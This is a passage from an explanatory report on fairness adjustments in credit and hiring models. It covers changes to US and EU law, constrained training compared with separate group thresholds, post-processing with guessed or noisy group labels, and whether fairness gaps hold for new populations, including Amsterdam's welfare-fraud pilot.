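Until recently, disparate impact rules also gave lenders a legal reason to narrow unjustified gaps, even if they had never intended to discriminate. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB guts core Equal Credit Opportunity Act protections*, a critical account by the National Consumer Law Center. Workers can still sue over disparate impact because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute.

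Credit law is less explicit. Regulation B had recognized disparate impact, which it called the "effects test", since 1977, based on the legislative history of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) explains that the CFPB now argues the Act's text contains no such test. The CFPB's final rule, issued in April 2026, took effect on July 21.

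The new rule also narrowed the exception for special purpose credit programs, which let lenders reserve credit for groups with a particular need. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define those groups. They may still use religion, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance, under stricter conditions.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in May, arguing that the Act does allow disparate-impact claims. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders have to follow it for now. The parties will file written arguments until January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually.

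Neither outcome would legalize separate thresholds by race, because the ban on considering race is a different part of Regulation B from the effects test. If the plaintiffs win, lenders will again have to justify or reduce gaps, but without using applicants' race in their decisions.

### Europe's exception for correcting bias

In European law, the first constraint is the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts the use of special categories of data. These include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age.

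Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) makes an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness. A provider may process the special categories of personal data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the special-category data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

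These conditions fit training and testing better than they fit separate thresholds. A provider can use group labels to fit and check a constrained model, then delete them. A lender with separate thresholds would need the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as it used the system. The duty to delete the data suggests that the exception is meant for a task with an end, although one could argue that each adjusted decision is itself a correction of bias. The exception also covers only data processing, and other laws determine whether a lender may treat two people differently because of their ethnicity.

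In its November 2025 Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed moving the exception to a new Article 4a. The proposal would extend the exception to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to other AI systems and models where the processing is necessary and proportionate. The final wording may differ. Even this broader exception would give permission to process data, not to set thresholds by group.

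### Do training constraints escape the objection?

Supporters of constrained training have a reasonable case under American employment law. The 1991 ban is on adjusting test results by group, and a constrained model produces its results without using anyone's group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley compare such training to designing a fair test in advance, which they see as consistent with the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of the candidates' race, but it did not forbid employers to consider fairness to all races when designing an exam.

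The case is weaker in credit. A lender may not take race or sex into account "in any system of evaluating creditworthiness", and a court could decide that a model trained to narrow racial gaps does so. A more specific danger is that, under the 2026 rule, neutral criteria can be illegal if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected characteristics. A constraint could fit that description because it may lead the model to give extra weight to features common in one group, and the lender adds it to raise that group's approval rate. Lenders could reply that they only chose the fairest of several accurate models. No court has settled which description is right.

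### The proxy argument

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that hiding group membership from a model doesn't stop it from sorting people by group. If the other features reveal the group exactly, a flexible model can reconstruct it and in effect apply a separate threshold to each group. If the features reveal it only partly, the model favors people who look like typical members of the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

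Lipton and colleagues showed this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also tended to have longer hair. A constrained model nearly equalized the hiring rates by giving weight to hair length. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted several long-haired men with much less experience.

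They then used about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate, so the researchers added bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only weakly. On the half of the data kept for testing, the constraint made the model reject 43 applicants it would otherwise have admitted, five of them women.

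The constraint raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further loss of less than one point of accuracy. The next table gives the same ratio, the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's, for five public datasets. The last column shows the ratio that separate thresholds achieved at the constrained model's accuracy.

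| Prediction | Protected attribute | Ordinary model | Constrained model | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to marketing | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit-card default | Sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaves | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

All the constrained results come from one method, which limits an approximation of the gap rather than the gap itself. Its failures on income and credit are therefore weak evidence about newer methods. The theoretical result is more general. For any given pair of approval rates, no model that ignores group membership is more accurate than applying a separate threshold to each group's true probabilities.

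The reply to constrained training is therefore right about accuracy and about harm within the favored group, though the harm in the admissions data was small. It applies less directly to equalized odds, because Lipton and colleagues tested only approval rates. One advantage they claim for thresholds is that better candidates always come first within each group, but the lotteries in equalized-odds post-processing can break that order.

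*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a model can worsen injustice by changing people's incentives. Lipton and colleagues also see a temptation for the organization to add features that predict the group but not the outcome, because they would make the constraint easier to satisfy. This doesn't make separate thresholds legal, but it does show that a model can, without using group membership, treat two equally qualified women differently because one has recorded characteristics more typical of men.

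### Post-processing with a guessed group

Post-processing can also use an estimate of the applicant's group, as Chen and colleagues' reversal rule does. For demographic parity, the rule uses only one number per decision, called a bias score. This score is the effect that reversing the decision would have on the gap between groups, divided by the classifier's confidence. The organization reverses every decision whose score passes a cutoff.

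Suppose groups $a$ and $b$ are equally large, $a$ has the higher approval rate, and the cutoff is 10. Two applicants both belong to group $b$:

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying | 52% | 48% |
| Original decision | Approve | Refuse |
| Estimated chance of belonging to $a$ | 80% | 10% |
| Effect on the gap | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Confidence | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Bias score | 30 | 40 |
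| Final decision | Refuse | Approve |

The rule is meant to help group $b$, but it denies the first applicant a loan because that person's record resembles those of group $a$. The second applicant gets a loan despite being less likely to repay. The proxy argument and the legal rule on intended proxies therefore apply to this kind of post-processing as much as to constrained training.

Equalized odds needs two bias scores per decision, one for each error rate. Chen and colleagues plot the scores as points and look for the straight line that best separates the decisions to reverse from those to keep. On the Adult income data, they used 3,000 points and tried the line through every pair, about 4.5 million lines. In a simulated example, tightening the tolerance from 15 percentage points to 1 restored some decisions that the looser rule had reversed, so no single score can rank decisions by how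 unfair they are under equalized odds.

The group estimates can come from another company's model, but the organization still needs a sample with recorded groups to choose the cutoff or the line. That sample protects the fairness target from poor estimates. Bad estimates reduce accuracy, but for demographic parity Chen and colleagues proved that the amount by which the gap exceeds its target depends mainly on the size $N$ of the sample. It is at most of order

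$$\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}.$$

This term is about twice as large for the 1,056 validation records in the COMPAS test as for the 5,000 in the Adult test, and the results are consistent with that difference. Under demographic parity on Adult, the gaps on new cases met or nearly met their targets, and the rule was more accurate than a constrained method at similar gaps. On COMPAS, the gaps were well above their targets, and a post-processing method that used each person's actual race did better.

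### Errors in the group records

Some organizations know each new applicant's group but have unreliable group labels in their old records. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, proved that fitting the 2016 method to such records never widens either gap if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true group and outcome, mistakes in the label must be unrelated to the model's decisions. Second, the two groups' rates of mislabeling must add up to no more than 100%, both among repayers and among defaulters.

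The second lender shows why this works. If 20% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, each labeled group contains some members of the other. The true positive rates then appear to be 0.76 and 0.64 instead of 0.8 and 0.6, and the false positive rates 0.18 and 0.12 instead of 0.2 and 0.1. The model looks fairer than it is, and the lender makes a smaller correction than it should:

| | True positive gap | False positive gap | Errors |
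|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 points | 10 points | 22.5% |
| Fitted with 20% wrong labels | 7.3 points | 3.6 points | 25.1% |
| Fitted with correct labels | 0 | 0 | 26.6% |

Awasthi and colleagues tested this on 1,885 people surveyed about drug use. They guessed each person's gender from two personality scores, neuroticism and agreeableness, and were wrong 40% of the time. A separate model predicted whether the person had used a given drug in the past decade. They fitted the correction with the guessed genders and applied it with the true ones, repeating the test 200 times for each drug. The gaps below are in percentage points, first for true positives and then for false positives.

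| Drug | Original gaps | Gaps after fitting with guesses | Errors: original | Fitted with guesses | Fitted with true genders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamines | 8.5, 10.6 | 7.6, 6.5 | 31.7% | 33.9% | 35.2% |
| Benzodiazepines | 7.4, 13.2 | 6.4, 10.0 | 35.1% | 36.9% | 39.0% |
| Cannabis | 9.2, 5.2 | 9.1, 7.3 | 21.4% | 22.7% | 25.5% |

The improvements were modest, as expected with labels this poor. The false positive gap for cannabis grew, but it also grew when the researchers used the true genders, which suggests that the sample was too small.

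The first condition is important. When Awasthi and colleagues put the labeling mistakes mainly where the Adult income model's own predictions were wrong, the gaps grew sharply even at moderate levels of error. A lender might satisfy the condition if it guesses race from surnames and repayment from income, but probably not if it guesses both from an applicant's address. The method also does not resolve the legal difficulty, because it still uses each new applicant's true group.

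### Averaging over both groups

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose a method for models that take the group as an input. They run the model twice for each person, once with each value of the group, and average the two scores:

$$\hat f(x) = \tfrac12\bigl(f(x,0) + f(x,1)\bigr).$$

Counterfactual averaging scores an applicant once as a man and once as a woman, then averages the two scores, so nobody has to know the applicant's sex. If the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, the final score is 0.65. Despite its name, the method changes only the recorded group, not the income, education or other features that might have been different in a person of the other group.

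They tested it with three kinds of model on three datasets. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then the gap, which is the size of the average odds difference in percentage points. The average odds difference is the mean of the groups' differences in true positive rate and false positive rate.

| Dataset | Model | Original | Counterfactual averaging | 2016 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 84.6%, 9.6 | 84.3%, 0.8 | 81.9%, 0.2 |
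| Adult | Random forest | 84.1%, 8.5 | 84.5%, 7.9 | 81.4%, 0.3 |
| Adult | Boosted trees | 86.9%, 7.3 | 86.8%, 4.7 | 84.4%, 0.2 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 66.6%, 20.3 | 66.5%, 13.1 | 62.0%, 0.2 |
| COMPAS | Random forest | 66.2%, 14.9 | 65.5%, 10.1 | 62.3%, 0.5 |
| COMPAS | Boosted trees | 66.2%, 15.0 | 65.6%, 11.0 | 62.4%, 0.4 |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 74.2%, 9.6 | 73.8%, 3.2 | 71.9%, 1.4 |
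| German credit | Random forest | 75.5%, 4.4 | 75.4%, 2.2 | 73.9%, 0.3 |
| German credit | Boosted trees | 74.8%, 5.3 | 74.9%, 2.0 | 72.9%, 2.2 |

Averaging lowered accuracy by at most about 0.6 points, but it left large gaps on COMPAS and barely helped the random forest on Adult. The reported differences are signed, so a gap in one error rate can cancel an opposite gap in the other, and a small average doesn't prove that equalized odds holds.

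Arévalo and Oliva also claim that the remaining equalized-odds gap is at most half the average difference between a person's two scores, and suggest using this limit to certify a model. The claim fails when the features themselves differ between groups. Suppose the first lender's model had a group input but ignored it. Each person's two scores would be equal, so the limit would be zero. But repayers would still have a higher average score in group $a$ than in group $b$, and the true positive rates would differ by 22.5 points.

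The method suits a model whose gap comes mostly from using the group directly. An American lender would find such a model hard to defend if the group were race or sex, because its scoring system would use a prohibited input, even if the lender later averaged out the effect.

### When the law changes

If a new law bans using group membership in decisions, a lender with separate thresholds for each group can comply within minutes by going back to a single threshold. It keeps its score, but the gaps between groups return. A lender whose model was trained under a fairness constraint can keep using it under the same ban. If the law then also forbids intended proxies for group membership, that lender has to train a new model, because the constraint has shaped the model's parameters and can't be switched off. A lender that adjusted an ordinary score can stop adjusting it.

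| Deployed system | Law bars using the recorded group in decisions | Law also bars intended proxies | Law bars collecting group data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds by recorded group | Return to one threshold; the gaps reopen | No further change | New cases can't be assigned a threshold |
| Reversal rule with a guessed group | May continue, if a guess doesn't count as using the group | Stop reversing decisions; keep the score | Continues, but nobody can refit or check it |
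| Constrained model without the group as an input | Continues | Probably needs a new model | Continues, but nobody can retrain or check it |
| Counterfactual averaging | Doubtful, because the model has a group input | Still doubtful; a new model is safer | Continues, but nobody can check the gaps |

The reverse change, restoring a duty to reduce unjustified gaps, would be harder for an American lender that now uses an ordinary score with one threshold. Because it couldn't set separate thresholds by race, it would have to justify the gap, find better data or train a different model. Outside mortgage lending, it might have to do this without knowing any borrower's race.

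## Do the adjusted rates hold for new people?

A rule that equalizes error rates on past records can fail to equalize them for new people, either because the sample of records was too small or because the population has since changed. This can happen with both post-processing and constrained training.

### How many cases it takes to see a gap

No sample can prove that two groups have exactly equal rates. Woodworth and colleagues give an example with two repayers in one group and three in the other. The approval rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the smaller group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the larger one, so the rates match only if the classifier approves all five people or none.

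Woodworth and colleagues therefore test for a gap of at least some size $\alpha$. The test takes the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates on the sample and raises an alarm if it exceeds $\alpha/2$. Suppose the true gaps are either zero or at least $\alpha$. The test then gives the right answer with probability above $1-\delta$ if the number of cases satisfies

$$n > \frac{16\,\ln(32/\delta)}{\alpha^2\,P_{\min}},$$

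where $P_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest combination of group and outcome, such as repayers in a minority. For a gap of 10 percentage points, 95% confidence and a rarest combination that makes up 10% of cases, this gives

$$\frac{16 \times 6.46}{0.01 \times 0.1} \approx 103{,}000 \text{ cases}.$$

A gap of five points would take four times as many.

The bound guarantees that 103,000 cases are enough, but it is conservative, and far fewer will usually do. A normal approximation suggests about 1,000 cases of the rarest combination, or 10,000 in all. A small lender with 4,000 applicants a quarter would still need seven or eight months of records to detect a 10-point gap reliably.

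### Eight evaluations of one tool

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, a September 2026 study of Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, shows how these errors arise in practice across 21 pairings of a model with a dataset. Its main counts concern demographic parity. The adjustment narrowed the gap in positive decisions in 9 of the 14 pairings where the gap started above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below five points.

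Four of the five failures with large initial gaps came from tiny groups. The study measured the gap between the most and least favored groups, however small they were. Its COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and only one Native American defendant, so a single decision could move the Native American rate from 0 to 100%. Excluding groups with fewer than 30 test records turns all four failures into improvements.

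The fifth failure was a random forest that predicted students' results in mathematics. It fitted its training records perfectly, so its scores looked far more reliable on those records than they were for new students. The study had chosen the thresholds on the same records, and the gap grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points. With thresholds chosen on records held back from training, it fell to 0.7 points. Fairlearn's default setting makes this mistake easy, because it trains the model and picks the thresholds on the same data. For the other two kinds of model, however, holding records back gave smaller improvements in all four comparisons.

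The harm in the three cases with small initial gaps is harder to interpret. Two of them came from agricultural loans, where the original models predicted default for about 2% of businesses, which leaves little room for a gap. ThresholdOptimizer chose its thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy. With the better model, this raised predicted defaults to between 16% and 19% for every type of business, although only 5% defaulted. Some of the wider gap may come from this new objective rather than the fairness rule. The study did not test thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy alone, which would have separated the two effects.

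The study tested only one post-processing method, and two of its eight evaluations use the same law school records. If those records count only once, the adjustment narrowed large gaps in 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 pairings, depending on which of the two evaluations is kept. Results were better for equalized odds, where the larger of the two error-rate gaps shrank in 12 of the 14 pairings that include both evaluations. Both exceptions were random forests.

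### Constraints that hold only in training

A flexible model can also satisfy a training constraint by memorizing the training records. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, proposed splitting the data in two, with one half used to set the model's parameters and the other to set the multipliers. If the model meets a limit on the first half only by memorizing records, it violates the limit on the second half, and the multiplier rises.

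Each constraint has only one multiplier, so the multipliers can fit few chance patterns. In the algorithms for which Cotter and colleagues proved guarantees, the difference between violations on the second half and on new people doesn't depend on the model's complexity. With $m$ constraints and $n$ records, this difference is roughly of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic terms.

They tested simpler versions, without those guarantees, on four datasets. Each entry below gives the error rate on new cases, then how far the worst constraint exceeded its limit, in percentage points. A negative number means every constraint was below its limit.

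| Task | Limits on | No constraints | One dataset | Two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-crime communities | False positive rates | 14.2%, 30.0 | 17.3%, 2.2 | 19.9%, −0.8 |
| Matching business listings | 19 rates | 15.6%, 27.8 | 22.2%, 7.3 | 22.1%, 7.2 |
| High income | Rates of positive decisions | 15.6%, 7.5 | 15.6%, 1.1 | 16.9%, 0.5 |
| Reoffending | True positive rates | 35.3%, 4.6 | 35.3%, 3.8 | 37.8%, 0.4 |

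The problem is clearest in the reoffending model. With one dataset, it met its limits in training with half a point to spare, but exceeded them by 3.8 points on new defendants, almost as much as the model with no constraints did. Splitting the data nearly removed the excess but added 2.5 errors per hundred cases, because the model learned from only half as many records. The researchers deliberately used an overly complex network for this task and the income task, so splitting the data might be less necessary with a simpler model. On the business listings, splitting made almost no difference.

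### Which changes in the population matter

Even a perfectly measured rule can fail if the population changes. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study changes in base rates. They assume that only the proportions of repayers and defaulters in each group change, while repayers still look like earlier repayers in their group and defaulters like earlier defaulters. Each threshold then keeps its true and false positive rates, because each rate is calculated only among people with one outcome. If equalized odds held before the change, it still holds.

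Take the first lender's rule at a cost ratio of four, which gives both groups a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 13.3%. Suppose a recession cuts the share of repayers in group $b$ from 40% to 30%. Both error rates stay the same, but other figures for group $b$ get worse:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 13.3% |
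| Approval rate | 40% | 33.3% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 80% | 72% |
| Lender's total profit, both groups | 267 | 133 |

The old rule still satisfies equalized odds after the recession, but its profit falls by half. New thresholds can't recover the lost profit, because the old rule is still the most profitable one that satisfies equalized odds.

Demographic parity is less durable. When a group's base rate changes, its approval rate changes by

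$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}) \times \text{change in base rate}.$$

The first lender's most profitable rule under demographic parity approves 30% of each group. In group $b$, its true positive rate is 67.5% and its false positive rate is 5%. After the same recession, that group's approval rate falls by 6.25 points, to 23.75%, while group $a$'s stays at 30%. Parity would still hold only if group $a$'s approval rate happened to change by the same amount, or if the classifier were useless.

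The lender can repair this without waiting to see who repays. Asiaee and Aryan estimate the new base rates from new applicants' records, then correct the scores and choose new thresholds. In the simplest version of the first step, the lender solves

$$0.675\,p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.2375,$$

which gives $p = 0.3$, the new share of repayers. Bayes' rule then lowers a score of 0.9 in group $b$ to about 0.85 and a score of 0.5 to about 0.39.

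In their simulations, the equalized-odds gap stayed near three points however far the base rates moved, while the demographic-parity gap grew from almost zero to more than 20 points. On Adult income records resampled to change the base rates, their method cut the demographic-parity gap from 18.9 points to 1.3, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. For demographic parity, most of the benefit seems to come from choosing new thresholds, since skipping the correction to the scores in a simulation left a gap of 2.3 points instead of 2.0. All these tests built in the assumption that only base rates change, so they don't show how often it holds.

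Equalized odds can fail if people with the same score start repaying at a different rate. Suppose a large employer closes, and people in group $b$ who scored 0.9 now repay only 70% of the time, although their scores haven't changed. Under the lender's equalized-odds rule, group $b$'s true positive rate falls to 76.5% and its false positive rate rises to 21.2%, compared with 80% and 13.3% in group $a$. Approval rates don't change, so a rule that satisfied demographic parity would still satisfy it, but the thresholds would no longer correspond to the risks the lender meant to accept.

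### Other states and later years

American census data suggest that moving a model to a new place is riskier than keeping it for a few years. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) found that states differed mostly in people's features, while changes within a state from 2014 to 2018 were mostly in the outcome rate. *Retiring Adult* (2021) tested an income model from one state on the other 49 and found that its demographic-parity gap varied widely between states, with or without post-processing. Over time, the gaps stayed stable and accuracy declined by similar amounts whether the researchers had used pre-processing, exponentiated gradient or post-processing, so neither post-processing nor constrained training clearly held up better. The stable parity gaps don't contradict Asiaee and Aryan, because base rates may have changed little or similarly across groups.

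*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained models on data from 80,000 Californians and tested them in 11 other states. When the fairness rule concerned error rates, both post-processing and training under a fairness constraint produced gaps larger than the target in every state. The paper's method, STABLE, came closest to the target in every state, and its gap varied least with the states' racial makeup. An older method, Shifty, reached small gaps on other datasets but lost up to 30 points of accuracy on the Adult dataset. An organization that expects to move into new regions may therefore do better to account for population differences during training than to rely on either standard approach.

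Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on 2013 surgeries at US veterans' facilities to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They tested the models every quarter through 2023, on almost 1.6 million later surgeries. The models had no fairness adjustment. For all three outcomes, the gap between women and men in specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, widened over the decade. A change in each sex's base rate alone would not have changed its false positive rate. Error rates equalized by equalized-odds thresholds set in 2013 would therefore probably have drifted apart too.

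Davis and colleagues also recalibrated each model whenever its overall calibration slipped. This returned the readmission model's specificity gap between the sexes to near its original size and slowed the gap's growth in the mortality model. In the pneumonia model, recalibration didn't affect the gap between the sexes or close a gap that had opened between Black and white patients. Keeping a model accurate for the whole population doesn't guarantee that the gaps between groups stay the same.

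### Amsterdam's welfare trial

Amsterdam tested a fairness correction on real applicants. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyzed results that the city calculated from its own records. In the first tests, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city nearly closed this gap by reweighting the training records and retraining the model. Reweighting is a form of pre-processing, so the case doesn't directly test equalized-odds thresholds or Lagrange multipliers.

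The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register says the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the 2023 live pilot, however, the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also flagged more people than intended and was barely better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications. The city ended the pilot that November and went back to caseworkers, who, by its own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

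Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of men and 17% of women, the gap would be three points with a standard error of almost two, so chance could produce it.

The population also differed from the training data. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city had chosen to equalize the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. That share is the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group with nothing to investigate, so it can change with base rates even when the false positive rate is constant. Lighthouse Reports concluded that a higher threshold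 could easily have reduced the excess flags, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

### Repair and monitoring

Resetting thresholds is usually a quicker fix than retraining a constrained model. But if the score has become much worse at separating repayers from defaulters in one group, the organization needs a better score whichever approach it uses.

For rules about error rates, collecting the data may take far longer than making the repair. Repayment can take years to observe, and the lender has no repayment records for people it refused. The lotteries in equalized-odds post-processing help a little. The first lender approves two thirds of the people in group $b$ who scored 0.5, chosen at random, so it can use their repayment records to estimate how the other third would have done. It learns nothing about people who scored 0.1, because it refuses them all. Approving 20 of them as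 a trial would cost about 70 units on average, more than a quarter of its profit. Demographic parity is much easier to monitor, since it requires only decisions and group labels.

A monitor should also detect small gaps that persist. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up how far the gap exceeds 11 points at each check and raises an alarm when the total passes 10. A steady gap of 14 points adds three points each time and sets off the alarm at the fourth check. In the study's simulation, the monitor flagged nine of the 21 adjusted models within two checks, because their gaps had never fallen below 10 points. It flagged another five within eight checks of the start of an artificial drift. The size of that drift was chosen for the simulation, so the result shows the alarm works but not how often real systems need it.

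In the veterans' pneumonia model, the calibration gap between the sexes narrowed while the accuracy gap widened, so a hospital that tracked only calibration would have thought the model was becoming fairer. Small groups can be hard to monitor even in large systems. With more than 1.7 million surgeries, Davis and colleagues had too few patients per quarter to study any racial groups except Black and white patients.

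After an alarm, the lender can compare recent scores with the original ones, separately for repayers and defaulters in each group. If the scores match, only the base rates have changed, and the equalized-odds thresholds still work. If they differ, the lender should recalculate the thresholds on recent cases and test them on cases it didn't use to train the model or set the thresholds.
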